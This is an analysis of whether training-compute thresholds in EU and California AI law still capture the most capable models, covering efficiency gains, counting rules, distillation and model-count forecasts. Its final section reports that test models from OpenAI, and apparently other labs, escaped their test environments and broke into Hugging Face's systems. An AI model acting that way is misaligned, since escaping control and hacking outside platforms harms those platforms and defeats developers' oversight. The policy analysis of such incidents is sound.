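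A legislator can reasonably plan for better methods in the main stage of training to cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of about two to three each year, and should expect post-training to add to that gain. The AlexNet figure of 1.7 is a cautious lower estimate. It is based on networks that researchers actually trained, but it covers one easy task and ends in 2019.

### What a fixed threshold permits after ten years

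Effective compute combines the growth of training runs with the improvement in methods:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

Hernandez and Brown describe effective compute as the computation researchers would have needed to reach a later result by scaling up older methods without improving them. By 2018, the largest training runs used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, and methods had become 25 times more efficient. Effective compute had therefore grown by a factor of about 7.5 million.

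Under a fixed threshold, the permitted training compute stays the same while the second factor grows. If efficiency improves a-fold every year, a model trained right at the threshold after t years is equivalent to one that would have needed a^t times the threshold when the law passed. Over ten years, the AlexNet rate and a rate of three times a year give

44^(10/7) ≈ 220 and 3^10 ≈ 59,000.

The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If that threshold is still in place ten years later, a model just below it could be as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods, or 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP at the faster rate of improvement. The larger figure exceeds the biggest training run that Nesov forecasts for 2031.

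The table extends each of the main estimates over ten years, with the published range in brackets.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Equivalent multiple of the threshold after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 90 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 220 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small language models, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1 | 1,700 |
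| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published results for image networks | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) | 10,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 20,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 10 billion |

The last column simply extends each rate over a decade, though none of these rates is sure to hold that long. Even at the lowest estimate, a threshold would become nearly a hundred times more permissive than when legislators chose it.

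The first failures come much sooner. A model that used m times the threshold's compute marks a level of ability that later developers can reach below the threshold after

T = ln m ÷ ln a

years. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 times the EU's threshold. At a gain of 1.7 times a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP after 1.4 years, in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force. At three times a year, this would have been possible after eight months, in November 2023, before the negotiators had agreed on the number. These dates assume that the developer had the best methods available, which leading companies often keep secret.

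### The access effect and the performance effect

Better methods help both small and large developers, so a law can respond to them in more than one way. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect benefits small developers, because a given level of performance costs less every year and more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance every year. It helps everyone, but developers with the largest budgets use it to reach abilities that nobody had before. The paper analyzes performance per dollar, so it covers cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

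GPT-3 illustrates both effects. Its training cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported that it could achieve the same performance for a tenth of that, which smaller developers could afford. By then the leading developers had moved on to larger training runs, such as Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's computation.

The delay between a leader and its followers can be estimated. Suppose a small developer has a hundredth of the leader's budget and never increases it. If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computation every year, as it has recently, the developer's effective compute grows about 4.5 times a year. It will match the leader's present model in

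ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 3.1 years.

At the AlexNet rate of 1.7, it would take almost five years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small runs gain less from new methods, it would take longer. A developer that releases its model's weights removes the delay, because others can use the model without training their own. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

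The access effect is a reason to lower a threshold. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to divide the threshold each year by that year's gain in efficiency. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would now be about 2 × 10^24 if efficiency improved at the AlexNet rate, and 3.7 × 10^23 if it tripled each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the same argument, but adds that if a single consumer graphics card could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control such models through compute.

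The performance effect supports a higher threshold only if a regulator wants to cover just the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest developers, so overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". As the leaders advance, older models fall behind the frontier. The number of FLOP that separates the leaders from the rest rises because chips become cheaper and budgets grow. Better algorithms alone would not raise it, because if every developer kept its training runs the same size, the same threshold would still pick out the largest ones.

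The record for training compute has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and followed the record would now be at about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, a threshold that followed the compute needed for a fixed level of ability would instead be at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. After three years, they would differ by a factor of about 730, and the gap would grow ninefold every year.

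Pilz and colleagues recommend using the delay between leaders and followers to prepare. Large developers would test for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments, which could build defences before those abilities spread. In some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may remain easier than defence, and governments might have to restrict the spread of particular abilities. If a threshold only rose with the frontier, governments would not see which smaller developers reached those abilities later.

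### Cheaper answers are a different measure

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the computation needed to train it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price was falling about 13-fold a year. The AI Index 2025 reported earlier that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold in two years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 280-fold figure beside the AlexNet result and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

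The price of using a finished model covers the computation it needs to answer, plus the seller's profit, so it can fall because of cheaper chips or stronger competition as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only by a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similarity between this last figure and the rate Ho and colleagues found for training is misleading, because one describes running a model and the other describes training it.

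Cheaper answers can require more training compute. Small models cost less to run, so a developer can train one on far more text than would be efficient for training alone. Patel and Han write that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the most efficient training would use. The price per answer can therefore fall while the compute used in training approaches or passes a legal threshold.

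The dollar cost of training is also a poor substitute for a count of operations. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy in a public contest fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The computation needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years. Cheaper cloud services, newer chips and better use of the chips' speed explain much of the difference.

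A legislator who mistook the 13-fold annual fall in prices for a gain in training efficiency would greatly overestimate how far a threshold must fall to keep covering the same abilities. Over ten years, a 13-fold annual change compounds to a factor of about 140 billion, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would seem to need lowering to 7 × 10^14 FLOP. That is less than a six-hundredth of AlexNet's training compute.

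## What computation does a training threshold leave out?

A program trained AlexNet by comparing the network's guess for each photograph with the correct label and adjusting the weights. AlexNet had no other kind of training, so counting that arithmetic covered all of it. Developers in 2026 train a model in several stages and use other models to write its training text, grade its answers or teach it directly. Legal thresholds cover the main stages but leave out most of the computation spent on those other models, on experiments and on running the finished model.

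When the EU drafted the AI Act, these omissions hardly mattered because pre-training, the long first run on general data, made up an estimated 90 to 99% of training compute. That estimate comes from a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Developers have since added other stages to make models better or cheaper to run. Regular updates to a threshold could offset more efficient pre-training, but Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers doubt that updates are enough when the kinds of training also change.

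### The counting rules

The EU's rule is the broadest. A recital of the AI Act covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The European Commission therefore tells developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, with a list of exceptions. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, developers count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates".

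California's SB 53 counts compute from "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology. The total "shall include" these stages, so others could also count, but none are listed. According to Epoch AI, the method for the revoked US order was to "sum compute across two stages", pre-training and post-training.

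| Computation | EU, 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 | Revoked US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counted |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Does not count, unless the new model starts from its weights | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not counted |
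| Training reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Research and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Tools and inference after release | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not counted |

The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that was trained with 1.3 × 10^25. The exceptions can change the total by much more than 30%.

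### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. All three laws count the computation used in both stages.

Companies rarely publish how much computation each stage of training takes. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured it for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 9% as many as pre-training. Most of that time was spent generating the model's attempts at training problems, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

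In FLOP, the stage nearly disappears. The model pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens and learned from about 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the two stages come to

pre-training: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^12 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

reinforcement learning: 8 × 32 × 10^9 × 18.7 × 10^9 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning therefore used about 0.4% as many operations as pre-training, or somewhat more if the team discarded many attempts. Chips do little arithmetic per second when generating text one token at a time, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time. Yet this stage raised scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests.

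The gap between hours and operations also makes operations easy to miscount. The Commission lets developers estimate operations by multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and utilisation. A developer who assumed the same utilisation for both stages of Olmo 3's training would overstate the operations in reinforcement learning about 22-fold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU*, a report from the Commission's research centre, points to the need for standard methods.

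### What an operation is worth at each stage

A threshold adds up operations as if they all contributed equally to a model's abilities. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers tested this by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

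The authors judge that using the same computation for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. If methods improve threefold a year, ten per cent more pre-training compute is equivalent to about one month of improvement in methods. But OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o or how much computation the extra training took.

There are fewer unknowns in the case of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, when reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 training steps. Those steps added only about 20% to the number of operations used to pre-train the base model.

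Part of the gain in both cases came from longer answers. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it replies, and this computation happens after training. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of longer answers from that of reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's published charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, computation for reinforcement learning would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the second gain.

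Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and newer training methods can more than double the improvement from the same increase in compute. But the charts suggest that reasoning training helps largely by teaching a model to use longer answers. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 therefore overstates how much the extra training would help if the model had to answer briefly.

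A controlled experiment from July 2026 shows that the value of each training stage also depends on the others. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small compute budgets to 32% at large ones. A weakly pre-trained model gained too little from reinforcement learning to justify a larger share.

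The result also depended on how the researchers measured success. Reinforcement learning helped considerably when a model had only one try at a puzzle, but more pre-training was often the better use of computation when it had 16 tries and needed only one success. The models were tiny. Pre-training them took between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is between a seventh of AlexNet's compute and about 140 times AlexNet's compute. If large models behave similarly, a legislator could not correct the total with a fixed multiplier, such as counting each operation in reinforcement learning ten times, because the right multiplier would change with the budget and the task.

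*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation used in reinforcement learning into generating answers, evaluating them and updating the model. It calls a single total "under-specified" because developers can split the same amount of computation among these tasks in many ways.

Leading companies now put much of their effort into this stage. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the major recent gains in ability have come from scaling it up. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace cannot last once the stage takes up a large share of a company's training budget, but by then it could account for most of the company's training compute.

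### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary training text shows only which token came next, so the student learns more from the same text. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

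Suppose a company trains a teacher with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the teacher processes every one of those tokens to provide its probabilities. The rule of thumb gives these totals:

| What the company counts | Calculation | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 6 × 30 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
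| Teacher's output for the student | 2 × 200 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.0 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Teacher's own training | 6 × 200 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting the teacher's training would raise the student's total from below the EU's threshold to more than three times the threshold. The European Commission says that developers need not include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". Its general rule probably covers the computation used to generate the teacher's output, because that computation contributes directly to the student's abilities, so the EU total would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company instead built the student from part of the teacher's weights, the Commission's guidelines would require it to include the computation that produced those weights, so two students with similar abilities could have very different legal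 totals.

There is good reason to leave out the teacher's training, since the teacher in this example exceeds the threshold itself and can be used to train many students. If the company divided the teacher's training compute equally among ten such students, each student's total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With twenty students, each total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the students would be no less capable.

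The exclusion works less well if the company never sells the teacher model. Under the guidelines, a model also counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service. A teacher model might qualify, but the Commission gives no example that settles the question.

### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much computation as pre-training the model. GPT-4o wrote most of the text. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that generating data caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs combined.

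The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Suppose a model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and generating its synthetic data takes another 25%. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer keeps the data private, and 9 × 10^24 if it publishes it. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. This is practical for data collected from the web, but odd for data a developer has just generated and published, because the developer knows that data is synthetic.

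Some newer uses of models do not fit easily into the category of synthetic data. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used models to create practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to select good text from a larger collection. The EU's general rule could cover the computation for both uses, but the Commission's examples do not include it.

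Reward models score answers that a simple program can't check, such as essays or mathematical proofs. Their quality affects how much another model can learn from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong reward model. A company may need to generate and assess millions of answers to train a reward model. The EU explicitly excludes this training from its count, but its general rule seems to include the computation a reward model uses to score another model's answers.

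Experiments are the largest omission. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 23% and 12% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in periods ending in 2025. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, not counting data generation. The Commission has good reason to leave out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". AlexNet's makers also ran experiments, and anyone who read their paper could use the lessons without repeating the work.

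### Models that another company has modified

A company can also continue training a finished model. In the EU, it generally takes on a developer's legal duties if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The European Commission expects most modifications to stay below the limit.

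The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. It chose one third because it expected that much training to change a model significantly, but much less can have that effect. The extra training for o1 used less than a tenth of the original model's training computation, and R1-Zero's used a fifth, so both would have fallen below the limit if a separate company had done the training. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a company had become the model's provider.

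Some modifications now far exceed the EU's limit. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total compute. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used nearly six times the original model's compute, or about 17 times the limit.

California's law counts the original training run and later modifications together, so the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5 would count toward Composer 2.5's total. That total would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5's training took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training it on about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, would take that much compute. Composer 2.5 therefore probably exceeds the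 EU's threshold, but reaching California's would require much more training.

### Tools and computation after release

A deployed model's abilities depend on what tools it can use and how long it can work. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model read files, run programs and consult databases, which makes the model much more useful for programming without further training. A user can also ask a model for many answers and keep the best one.

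*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses to answer. It suggests that a model might need 10^26 FLOP of training to perform a task if it must answer immediately, but only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather than experimental, but more inference can clearly make up for some training.

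The boundary between training and inference depends partly on timing. During reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts the same way it later writes answers for customers. The EU counts the computation used for the attempts, because they improve the model before release, but not the computation used for customers' answers, even though a popular model may eventually use more on those than it did in training.

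*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. A developer would find this hard to do before release, because each customer decides how much computation to buy. The amount needed for a given result also changes quickly, so a fixed limit on inference would go out of date too. Epoch AI found that one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while another needed 5 million that December. OpenAI charged more per token for the newer model, so the cost fell only about threefold.

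### Can a rough total still pick out the right models?

Despite their criticisms, Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. If so, the compute total could still serve as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler propose. Shen and colleagues' chess experiment supports this view, because models with better pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Companies still have reason to pay for large runs because reasoning training builds on a strong base model rather than replacing the need for one.

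This is a good argument for ranking models by compute, at least when the differences are large. The omissions in the distillation example changed the total by a factor of about four. An error of that size would not lead a regulator to confuse a run of 10^24 FLOP with one of 10^27, but it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a 10^25 threshold.

The ranking is also less reliable when developers divide their computation differently. For example, after OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, a regulator who examined only its largest model would probably have picked GPT-4.5 and missed the generally stronger GPT-5. Distilled student models are even more likely to be missed, because their developers make them small on purpose. California's legislators foresaw a version of this problem. They wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind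 the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

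## Do the thresholds in force still catch the most capable models?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still catches nearly every leading model, along with dozens that are no longer advanced. The 10^26 threshold used by California and other American states covers far fewer models, but it misses some of the best. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

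Outsiders can check little of this, because companies rarely publish training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the models tracked by Our World in Data have no compute estimate, and that the existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

### Models above 10^25

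Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such training runs. They also searched benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The list has 33 models from twelve developers, with all versions built on the same base model counted as one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Others came from young companies such as Inflection and Mistral, and one, Metabrain, came from the oil company Aramco.

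The total is uncertain because many models are close to the threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, nine are below 2 × 10^25, and such estimates are often off by a factor of two. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are under the threshold but that could be over it. The true total in mid-2025 could therefore have been between about 24 and 55.

Of the models on the list, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

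Specialists disagreed about how many models California's law covered when it passed. Brookings wrote that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie's account is more convincing, since Grok-3 would still be above the threshold even if the estimate of its training compute were four times too high.

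### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total computation that developers will use for AI. Past training runs suggest that it will grow 6.3 times a year, while another researcher forecasts 3.4 times. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, which yields 4.1 times a year.

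They then assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

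| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

A simple formula can reproduce most of this. Suppose the year's largest run takes M FLOP, and that this is a share s of all the computation spent on training released models that year. If spending on each size of model rises in proportion to the size, as it roughly did in the past, the number of new models above a threshold X is

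new models in a year ≈ (1 ÷ s) × ln(M ÷ X).

Kumar and Manning let s vary between 5% and 50%. At a typical value of about 16%, and with a largest run of 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives about 29 new models above 10^25 in a year and half as many above 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold every year, each year adds about nine more new models than the year before. The forecast's medians follow this pattern, with 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total therefore grows faster every year, though not exponentially.

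The formula also shows why the ranges are wide. There are about 92 new models above 10^25 if the largest run takes 5% of the year's training compute, but only nine if it takes 50%. The number of models a regulator has to deal with depends heavily on how many companies can afford training runs close to the largest in size.

### How the forecast has fared

Kumar and Manning first tested their method on past years. For the end of 2023, it predicted 13 to 44 models above 10^24 FLOP, and their data contained 19. All the other counts also fell within the predicted ranges. This was an easy test because they had used data from the same years to build the forecast.

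The number of known models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025, already within the forecast range for the end of 2025. If developers have kept adding models at that pace, about one and a half a month, the total is now around 60, which would be within the forecast range for 2026 but below the median of 77.

The forecast for the number of models above 10^26 may be too high. By the end of 2025, Grok-3 and Grok 4 were above that threshold, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 probably were too, which would make four models, within the forecast range of 3 to 11. For 2026, outsiders have published estimates or informed guesses above 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos and Mythos 5. Those would bring the total to seven, compared with a forecast of 12 to 38. Many of the year's leading models have no estimate, so the true number could still be within the range. But McCandlish's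 statement is a reason to expect a low total, because Anthropic made five of the 33 models on Epoch AI's earlier list.

The prediction for the largest runs has been more accurate. The median forecast was that two models would exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under that level, and the guess for Mythos 5 is just over it.

The number of models with legal duties will differ from any of these counts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and that video generators might not count as general-purpose models. But a company that modifies another developer's model can take on duties of its own. The forecast also covers only notable models, so its medians for thresholds far below the frontier are more likely to be too low than too high.

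### Frontier models below 10^26

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which Claude models he meant or how far below 10^26 they were. He has access to the figures, but Anthropic had an interest in the answer because it was then arguing for a federal threshold of 10^25. His statement is consistent with the guesses that put Claude Mythos and Mythos 5 at around 10^27, since he said "most" and not "all".

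Other evidence makes the statement plausible. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, so it would have used about 10^26 FLOP. That is so close to California's threshold that nobody outside the company could say whether the model was covered. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 also supports the statement. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer could match that model at the end of 2026 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

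*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the models McCandlish had in mind, the highest-scoring model on the index is not a "frontier model" under California law.

If Anthropic has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, as seems likely, it remains a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold or report incidents involving that model. A company that never trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the law, however capable its models are.

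In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment used DeepSeek as an example of such a company. DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that outsiders could hijack them far more easily than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie also warned that better methods could bring more capable and riskier models below the threshold.

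GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be another example. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier GLM-4-Plus took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so GLM 5.3 would have needed almost three times that much compute to reach California's threshold.

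California's legislators considered covering such models. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, in part by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue level for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

Claude models below 10^26 are probably still above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI puts three mid-sized Claude models from 2024 and 2025 at between 3.4 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The clearest known case of a leading model below 10^25 is DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

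6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The reinforcement learning that followed would not have tripled this total, which it would have had to do to reach 10^25.

### Why California's law did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally got out of their test environment in July 2026, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within days, but that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

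There are three possible reasons. The models may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, the incident may not have met the law's definition of reportable, or the law may not cover models still in testing.

The best-supported reason is SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The statute lists four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

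SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the kinds of conduct that can count, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face involved conduct of this kind, but nobody has reported harm near the scale SB 53 requires. The definition could therefore have excluded the break-in even if both models had been trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP.

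OpenAI's own proposal concerned the second and third reasons. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. As Constantin describes it, the request did not include a lower compute threshold. But a model partway through training may not yet have reached 10^26 FLOP, so the stage of development and the compute threshold may be hard to separate.

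Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a minimum training cost, so it would not have covered the two models either if they had fallen below 10^26. Wiener's criticism therefore makes sense only if the problem was what the law requires of developers rather than the threshold.

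California published its own recommendations in November 2026 in the report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing both during training and after release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These would address the definition and the stage of development.

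The report also recommends baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, these would also cover developers below 10^26 FLOP, but the announcement does not link the recommendation to the Hugging Face case or propose a new threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

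The incident definition alone therefore excluded the break-in. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, so it is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it. The case is good evidence that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, but it does little to show that the 10^26 threshold is set at the wrong level.

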